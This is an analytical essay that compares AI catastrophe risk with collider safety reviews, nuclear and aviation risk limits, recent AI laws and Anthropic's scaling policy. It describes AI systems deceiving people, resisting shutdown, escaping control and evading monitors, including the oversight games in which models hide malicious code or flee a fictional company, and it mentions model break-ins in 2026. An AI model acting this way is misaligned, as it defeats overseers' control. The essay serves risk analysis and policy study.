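CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at much higher energies, and by 2008 the main worry was microscopic black holes. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) repeated the cosmic-ray argument. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the two largest detectors. Cosmic rays of at least equal energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, which Ellis and colleagues estimate is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is a billion for the Sun and about 10³¹ for the stars of the visible universe.

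Speed mattered here too, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth. Ellis and colleagues noted that physicists broadly agree that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, although nobody had observed this directly. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to catch them, and the black holes would have consumed those stars from the inside, but such stars still exist.

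### How small is small enough?

Kent complained that nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven panel said a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase and wrote that it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable.

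Kent multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive. The CERN group's bound of two in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths, and the panel's weakest bound gives 60,000. He argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size. This multiplication is ordinary practice in risk analysis, though the leader of the CERN group called it "absurd". Kent stressed that his figures were upper limits, not estimates. The evidence was equally consistent with a true risk of zero.

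Kent based a limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so a consistent limit for global catastrophe would be well below one in 10¹⁵ per year, and lower still if future generations count.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which measures marginal risk against nature and accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by saying that everybody dies of something. If Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is right, AI fails even this lenient test, because its risk is about 1% a year, or ten million times the asteroid risk.

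### When the argument itself may be wrong

A bound of one in a billion is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. The probability people care about has another part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

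The upright bar means "given that". Suppose an argument yields a risk of one in a billion and looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that disaster is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again one in 1,000. Then:

P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the original figure to one in a trillion would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the CERN review, once spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

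If anything, one in 1,000 underestimates the chance of human error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In 1954, weapons physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Kent's own paper misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015.

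The case for RHIC's safety shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is. Even if such disasters destroyed nearly every planet, any remaining observers would be living on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got an upper bound on the risk of one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the CERN group's.

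The formula is also hardest to use here, because its answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what that chance is. Critics objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world as dropping it. When an experiment does have a plausible way of causing disaster, they recommend making several independent arguments for its safety, so that one can hold if another fails. They credit the physicists' work on black holes with doing this.

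### What carries over to AI

The formula matters most to people who think the risk is tiny, and makes almost no difference to someone who already puts it at 10%. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Klainerman is right about recursive self-improvement, and would put the extinction risk at 5% if he is wrong. That reader's overall estimate must be at least one in 2,000, even if there is no risk when Klainerman is right. A lab's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs the same correction for the chance that the argument is wrong.

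The physicists' reasons for confidence apply poorly to AI. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a sceptic of AI risk, attributes the confidence at Los Alamos to laws of nuclear reactions that were "straightforward and fairly well understood". AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a system more capable than any yet built will do. They also have no natural experiment, such as observations of many planets whose inhabitants built such a system and survived.

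The closest substitute is the record of existing models, which has the same weakness as the evidence from the Moon. Lunar collisions were similar to RHIC's, but their debris moved at a different speed, and the risk depended on that speed. Future models may likewise be similar to today's except in how well they can deceive people and resist shutdown.

AI developers have one advantage because AI becomes more capable in steps, and smaller accidents may come first. The atmosphere would have caught fire without warning. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters of the same kind. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 allow such a check, and the result is not reassuring.

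Another difference is that the physicists who reviewed the colliders thought disaster was all but impossible, while many of the people who build AI do not think that about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this difference to answer the worry that high enough stakes can make any far-fetched fear seem urgent. It argues that this worry has little force when the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". These probabilities are still only judgements, but a company deciding whether to proceed has nothing better to go on.

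### The Compton constant

In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark, by then a prominent AI safety campaigner, proposed that AI companies do their own version of the Trinity calculation. He and three of his MIT students had defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, and he said his own calculation had given 90%. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

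The students' paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), is a more modest attempt. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied whether a weaker AI that people trust can supervise a stronger one that they don't. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one game Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program, and in another it tries to escape from a fictional AI company. They rated the models on the scale used for chess players and looked at a gap of 400 points. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points out of eleven.

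From the fitted results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across that gap with the best number of intermediate supervisors. The estimates were 9.4% for the escape game, 10% for the malicious code and 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar. For debates, where the Guard judges which of two models is right, the estimate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Three of the four games thus have failure rates close to Tegmark's 90%, but they are still games. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to cheat, the malicious code was often obvious to humans, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. Engels and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that a real estimate would need more realistic tests. Ord's formula works against very high estimates as well as very low ones, because an argument this likely to be flawed cannot support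 90%. The labs may not even rely on this safeguard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight methods in production.

The paper is more useful on repeated risks. If each new generation of AI carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, the chance that people are still in control after n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per generation, people have probably lost control by the seventh. At three in a million, it would take about 231,000 generations for the chance of having lost control to reach 50%.

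In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) thinks the labs cannot build a superintelligence. The Compton constant assumes that someone has built one, so Newport could accept a constant of 90% and still think the overall risk is negligible. To estimate its own extinction risk from the constant, a company would have to multiply it by the chance that it builds a superintelligence, and allow for losses of control that people survive.

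Kent's criticisms of the colliders also apply to Tegmark's proposal. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate, but Tegmark would have the companies calculate the risk themselves. Kent also wanted people to agree beforehand on a limit for acceptable risk. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, had at least decided what probability would make him stop. Without such a limit, a company could calculate a Compton constant of 5%, call it low and carry on training.

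## Nuclear reactor limits, and AI laws without a number

Before a reactor starts up, nuclear regulators decide how much risk they will tolerate, and the operator has to show that the plant stays within that limit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants governments to treat AI companies the same way. He proposes capping the yearly risk of losing control of AI at one in 100 million. None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States contains such a figure.

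### How a regulator decides that a reactor is safe enough

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the country's reactors and sorts their risks into three bands. The basic measure in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, is the yearly chance that an accident at the plant will kill a particular person, such as someone who lives next to the fence. ONR considers a chance above one in 10,000 unacceptable and a chance below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, it tolerates the risk if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. These figures limit the danger to one person rather than the frequency of accidents, so an accident that harmed nobody would not count towards them.

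"Reasonably practicable" is a demanding standard. An operator can turn down a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that the regulator has no formula for this, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, so an operator might have to spend up to £10 million to avoid harm worth £1 million. The duty applies in all three bands, even the lowest.

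That duty is law, but most of the numbers are only guidance for inspectors. Even so, an operator whose plant exceeds the upper figure must show that no quick improvement is practicable and produce a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise ONR considers closing the plant. Breaching the conditions of a nuclear licence is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or prison. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for the type of reactor being built at Hinkley Point, compares the design's calculated risks with the regulator's targets.

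The numbers come from risks that people already ran. In 1992 ONR's predecessor, the Health and Safety Executive, observed that hardly any large group of British workers accepted a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000, a level typical of the riskier jobs in mining and roofing. It took that as the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at one in 10,000, because the public cannot choose whether to be exposed and some people are especially vulnerable to radiation. That was also the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident that year. One in a million was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which few people worry about.

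No operator can prove by waiting that a reactor will have a serious release less than once in a million years. Engineers instead calculate the chance from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. They list everything that could start an accident, draw a tree of what might go wrong next, and give each branch a probability. The Executive's simplified example begins with the pumps that supply water to the boilers. Similar pumps elsewhere fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, and experience and experiments suggest that the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it has to work. The chance that both fail is:

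1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million per year

An inspector would accept that, unless one event could disable both systems. A single power cut can stop two backup pumps that share an electricity supply, so multiplying their failure rates would make them look much safer than they are. The inspector may then insist that one pump run on electricity and the other on steam.

The calculation leaves out some kinds of human error. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled one safety system after another to carry out a test. To allow for such errors, the Executive decided in 1988 that the true chance of an uncontrolled release could be up to ten times the calculated figure of one in a million per year. It also warned against taking a figure such as one in a million literally.

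Experience provides a partial check on estimates of reactor risk. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the cores of at least five have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. All five reactors were old designs, so their record doesn't refute the estimates for new ones, but anyone who claims a much lower risk has to explain what has changed.

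Regulators set stricter limits for accidents that would kill many people. For an accident that would eventually kill 100 or more, ONR lowers both its figures tenfold, to one in 100,000 and one in ten million per year. In the United States, the goal for a large release of radioactivity that reaches people before they can evacuate is one in 100,000 per year, according to EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

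Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour covers a narrower event, any single fault in an aircraft that would prevent a safe landing. Regulators derived the figure from a record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided that tenth of the accident rate among them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophe is acceptable.

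### Russell's one in 100 million

When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published its ratings of AI companies in December 2025, Russell demanded proof that the companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). He called this "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" and said that the companies instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three. In his statement to the US Senate, he wrote that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators.

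Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports Russell's argument that if we accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that on another occasion Russell gave the accepted chance of a meltdown as one in a million, but again gave one in 100 million for extinction, which he compared to the risk from an asteroid. His starting point changed by a factor of ten and his answer stayed the same, which suggests that he chose the answer partly because it is round and very small.

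Russell's starting figures fit a large release of radioactive material much better than a meltdown. In 1992 the British objective for a large release was one in ten million reactor-years, and the NRC once considered a guideline of one in a million, though NRC (1998) records that its staff had trouble developing it. Neither of his figures is a regulator's limit for a meltdown. The American goal for core damage is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than one in ten million. A core can melt without harming many people outside if the building around it holds, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. Russell seems to have had a disaster like Chernobyl in mind and to have called it a "meltdown".

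Correcting the slip wouldn't rescue the labs. If Russell had started from the American figure for core damage and made it 10 to 100 times stricter, as he did with one in ten million, he would have set the extinction limit at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. The estimate of 10% or more that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave after Jacob Coxon's resignation covers a decade, so it needs converting. If the risk is the same every year and comes to exactly 10% over ten years, then:

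yearly risk = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05%

This is about a million times Russell's limit and 1,000 to 10,000 times the looser limit. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Applied to limits of one in 100 million and one in a billion respectively, both multiples imply a yearly risk of 0.1%, so he wasn't exaggerating but using a lower estimate than Hubinger's.

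The comparison favours Russell in one respect, because reactor limits apply to a single plant and Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry. But a lab responsible for a fifth of that risk would still create a risk of about 0.2% a year, 200,000 times Russell's limit. Russell applied the limit of one in 100 million to extinction when he spoke to Whitworth, but to loss of control in the statement that Cumming quotes. The second version is stricter, since people might survive a loss of control.

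Assuming the same risk every year is convenient but probably wrong. Most people who fear extinction from AI expect the danger to rise sharply when a company builds a system far more capable than humans. Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem, because some repairs make a plant more dangerous for a few weeks. ONR's draft principles require the operator to assess such periods separately and not to rely on averaging the risk over a longer time. Under the same rule, a lab couldn't justify one very dangerous training run by averaging its risk over that year and nine safer ones.

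### Why a limit has to fall as the harm grows

A yearly chance of death of one in 10,000 is the same for someone living beside a reactor whether the danger comes from the reactor or from an AI system on another continent. But the reactor threatens a limited number of people, while extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. The table shows several yearly risks multiplied by the world's population.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths per year |
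|---|---|---|
| 1 in 95 | Hubinger's estimate, taken as 10% over ten years | 86 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | ONR's upper figure for one person's risk | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | ONR's lower figure for one person's risk | 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's limit | 82 |
| 1 in 8 trillion | ONR's upper figure for 100 deaths, scaled to everyone | 0.001 |

An AI industry that only just met the British limit for individuals would thus cause an expected 820,000 deaths a year. Nobody would call that safe, so a limit designed for a reactor's neighbours doesn't work for a danger to everyone.

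The last row uses ONR's limit for large accidents. A one in 100,000 chance of killing 100 people comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low when 8.2 billion lives are at stake, the chance would have to be about one in 8 trillion. Russell's limit is some 80,000 times looser, so even if it seems extreme, it is lenient compared with what reactor standards imply for a harm of this size. Adrian Kent, who criticised the safety reviews of particle colliders, used the same kind of reasoning to reach a limit even stricter than one in 8 trillion.

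Governments don't apply the scaling consistently. In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive considered Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames where, even after safety improvements, the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about one in 5,000 per year. It used this figure as a guide to how much risk society would tolerate when it had little choice, but added that society could reasonably demand a lower risk where it did have a choice, as with nuclear power. Superintelligence is also a choice, at least for humanity as a whole, so the stricter approach seems right.

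### Could anyone show that an AI system meets the limit?

Ziosi and colleagues say that a lack of historical data makes it harder to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. The usual substitute is expert judgement, but experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of thousands.

Nuclear regulators also began without a number. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that nobody could calculate the overall risk of an ordinary American reactor until 1975, when many were already running. Before that, regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required strong containment buildings and distance from the public. ONR (2014) keeps this approach for dangers of unknown size and tells inspectors to err on the side of safety. Regulators can therefore be strict with a company without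 a number for its risk. In the nuclear case, they treated ignorance as a reason to require more protection, not to let a company judge its own risk.

But engineers in the 1950s knew roughly how bad a reactor accident could get. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, because the heat would scatter the fuel before the reaction built up. The engineers could therefore design a building for the worst case. Nobody can yet describe a container that would hold a system much more intelligent than its designers, and this is a better objection to comparing AI with reactors than the missing data.

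A fault tree also assumes that people can list the ways a system might fail, which is difficult even for ordinary software. In 1992 the Executive would not accept claims that software in a reactor's safety system failed less often than about once in 10,000 demands, because nobody could test every combination of inputs. It wanted a simpler backup system without software. Suppose a regulator likewise assumed that an AI company's best safeguard failed once in 10,000 attempts. To reduce the yearly chance of failure to one in 100 million, the company would need a second safeguard that was just as good and completely independent, and its models could try something dangerous no more than once a year. With 1,000 attempts a year, the chance would be one in 100,000. If both safeguards were AI monitors trained in the same way, they might miss the same attempts, and the second would add almost no protection.

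ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for sabotage and theft, because there the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" who plans around the defences. A misaligned AI system might likewise look for the one fault that its engineers forgot, so methods designed for mechanical failures may be the wrong tool for it. This is a strong objection to Russell's choice of a single number. It gives the labs little defence, though, since ONR still inspects a plant's security and can act if it is poor. For now, the numerical approach suits misuse better. Ziosi and colleagues describe work that breaks nine types of cyberattack into steps and estimates how much AI helps at each.

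Critics such as Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and make a guess look like a measurement. A company that had to produce a number below one in 100 million would have a strong incentive to adjust its assumptions until it got one. Toby Ord and his colleagues' argument about flawed safety reports also applies: a claim of one in 100 million is credible only if the chance that the reasoning is wrong is similarly tiny. The NRC's own advisers had doubts about far less strict limits. In 1980 they proposed separate goals for preventing a core melt and for containing one. They thought it would be hard to demonstrate a melt frequency much below one in 10,000, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and several failures at once.

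If reactor engineers struggled to demonstrate one in 10,000, no AI company is likely to demonstrate one in 100 million soon. Russell's demand therefore amounts to a ban on superintelligence until the science improves. He would probably accept that description. Whitworth reports that Russell signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely, and that he thinks a safe route exists but the companies aren't taking it. Anyone who wants the technology sooner has to propose a looser limit and argue for it.

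False precision matters less when judging today's labs, because even if Hubinger's figure were 1,000 times too high, the corrected figure would still be about 1,000 times above Russell's limit. A limit can be useful even when nobody can measure the risk accurately, because it shows how good the evidence would have to be. In 1979, the NRC's advisers similarly defended numerical goals as yardsticks for engineering judgement.

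The table of expected deaths understates what is at stake, because extinction is not just a very large number of deaths. An average of 82 deaths a year would really mean many years with no deaths and perhaps one with 8.2 billion, after which nobody could rebuild or learn from the mistake. People who would have lived later would never be born. The NRC's advisers proposed a small adjustment of the same kind, giving one accident that quickly killed many people slightly more weight than many accidents that together killed as many. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths should want a limit below Russell's.

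### What the laws require

In February 2026 Russell urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *“Chernobyl-Scale Disaster” Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The laws passed so far instead require companies to choose their own standards, publish or document them, and follow them.

The European Union comes closest to the language of nuclear safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also add a safety margin in case tests missed some of a model's abilities, those abilities improve after the assessment, or people get around the safeguards.

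The Code does not set an acceptable chance of disaster. A company may express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a position in a grid, or as a range of probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues quote the Code's example of a range, which gives the probability as "X-Y%" and the damage as "X-Y EUR". The company fills in the numbers and decides how high they may go. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out the safety margin. A nuclear operator may also have its own criteria, but ONR compares the results with figures the operator did not choose.

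California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law gives numbers for the harm but not for how likely it must be to count as a "material" risk. A company's lawyers could call a chance of one in 100 material, or say that a chance of one in 10,000 is not, and the text would not settle whether they were right.

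The definition also puts an incident that injures 51 people in the same class as one that kills everybody. Nuclear regulators deal with large accidents mainly by making the standard stricter as the harm grows, and nothing in the definition does that. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. A company that published weak rules and followed them would comply with that part of the law.

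New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The ban set no numerical limit on risk, but it would have let a court decide that a risk was too high. It was the only clause that would have made the size of the risk a reason to keep a model off the market. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's law, so companies face similar rules in both states. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

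Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could make companies' promises more reliable, since outsiders now mostly have to take a lab's word for what it does internally. But if auditors use a company's own framework as their standard, a clean audit will show that the company followed it, and the remaining risk could still be large or small.

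None of these rules sets a tolerable probability of catastrophe, either for one company or for all companies combined. This is understandable, because there is no accepted way today to check a limit of one in 100 million, and a legislature that chose one in 100 would have to defend permitting 82 million expected deaths.

### Why companies measure capabilities

Companies have filled the gap mainly with capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and designs tests for it. If a model shows that ability in the tests, the developer has to add particular safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies use a threshold to halt release or development, while others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, set a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger protection than the last.

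There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit on AI risk. A company can test today whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, but calculating the chance of a pandemic would also require knowing how many people want to start one, how skilled they are and how well governments would respond. Colleagues who disagree wildly about the chance of extinction can still agree on a test result. Nuclear regulators often work in a similar way. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects an operator to begin with proven engineering practice, then use risk calculations to find weaknesses and confirm the result.

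Proven practice is hard to define for AI. In the nuclear industry, it includes methods that have worked in comparable plants for years. There are no comparable cases for AI systems more capable than people, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said that existing methods only "nudge" models towards better behaviour. A threshold triggers a safeguard but doesn't show how much risk is left once the safeguard is in place. Two labs could follow identical rules, with one leaving a risk of one in 1,000 and the other a risk of one in a billion.

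Each threshold also covers only one danger, so several risks that a company would accept individually can add up to a total it would reject. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company frameworks rarely explain how to add up the risks, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

A company that uses marginal risk, the other common measure, does not have to estimate the total risk. If a rival's model already gives a would-be attacker the same help, releasing another may change little, and it would be odd for a regulator to ignore that. ONR also makes comparisons, expecting a new reactor design to be at least as safe as similar plants operating or under construction anywhere in the world. But the design must also meet ONR's own limits, however poor the standard elsewhere, whereas AI companies have adopted the comparison without such limits.

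A lab might still reply that its presence makes other companies safer. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which safety engineers sometimes accept an added risk in one place if it brings an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. ONR considers whether stopping work at one site could increase the danger at another, but only after it has judged whether the operator has reduced its own risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It records the two judgements separately, and may let the work go ahead for the sake of safety elsewhere without changing the first.

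## Anthropic's claim that a careful lab lowers the total risk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that his company makes other AI companies safer. He reasons that others will build powerful AI anyway, but that a careful company at the frontier can do safety research on the most capable models, set an example and campaign for laws that bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that this idea led to Anthropic's founding and that the world could face less risk from AI with the company than without it.

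Amodei calls the process a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its accounts of risk help the public to supervise the industry. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei also asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, likes this but worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that some recruits who want to fit in may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

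Safety frameworks are probably the best evidence for Amodei's theory. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Other developers followed, and California now requires large developers to have one. Someone else might have invented frameworks if Anthropic hadn't, but a rule is easier to pass when a successful company already follows it.

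Amodei also admits the main drawback of the race to the top. It works best for the company in front, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### "Very small" risks and a promise to stop

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

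This goes much further than saying that Anthropic lowers the total risk, since a very small risk might fall within an absolute limit. But Amodei gives no figure for "very small", and the right choices include ones that governments and rival companies must make. He has also put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, so he presumably doubts that everyone will choose well. Ortutay reported that Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

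Amodei also says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is very hard to meet, because someone can believe that safe superintelligence is possible and also that no company, including their own, is on course to build it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, seems to hold roughly that view, which would not oblige Anthropic to stop. Outsiders also can't check what Amodei believes, and the promise doesn't include a probability of disaster at which he would stop.

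### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic once made a firmer promise, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep "risks below acceptable levels". If safeguards fell behind, the company would have to pause. Anthropic chose the acceptable level itself and gave no number, but the standard did not depend on what anyone else did.

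In the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but gave itself six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, and dropped the requirement to use tests fixed in advance. It also disclosed some small breaches of the first version, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for dangerous models need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. It reasoned that the danger of biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

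On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December. It has one list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

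Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. It acknowledges giving up the earlier policy's promise to bring its models' "absolute risk levels" down to acceptable ones regardless of what other developers did.

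For some dangers, including help with known biological weapons, Anthropic still expects to meet the stricter list. It makes no such forecast for AI that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It expects to lead the industry in reducing the risk from such AI, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". This is the kind of AI most likely to lead to the superintelligence Hubinger fears.

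An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic makes no promise for the case it used to justify the rewrite, in which a careless rival is close behind. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but every company has that freedom without a policy.

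Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In July 2026 it specified that AI which greatly speeds up research does not cross the highest threshold if other sources of progress have slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. This is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the work of improving AI before the threshold applies.

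In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects to this habit of revision. The original idea was for companies to agree in advance how they would respond if certain things happened. He thinks a company should honour a threshold even when it feels that a particular case shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". Otherwise it will find reasons for an exception whenever it is in a hurry to release something. He now takes such policies seriously but not literally, though he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about which models to release.

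GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more forgiving. It thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI is right about honesty, since a promise that a company would break under pressure doesn't protect anyone. But Anthropic dropped this promise before anyone had found out whether the company would keep it.

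### What "low" risk covers

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. It has committed to acknowledging when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the marginal risk small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board, must both approve. Anthropic can therefore go ahead on the grounds that the marginal risk is small, even when it reports that the absolute risk is significant.

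Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but does not include cyberattacks among its main threats. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

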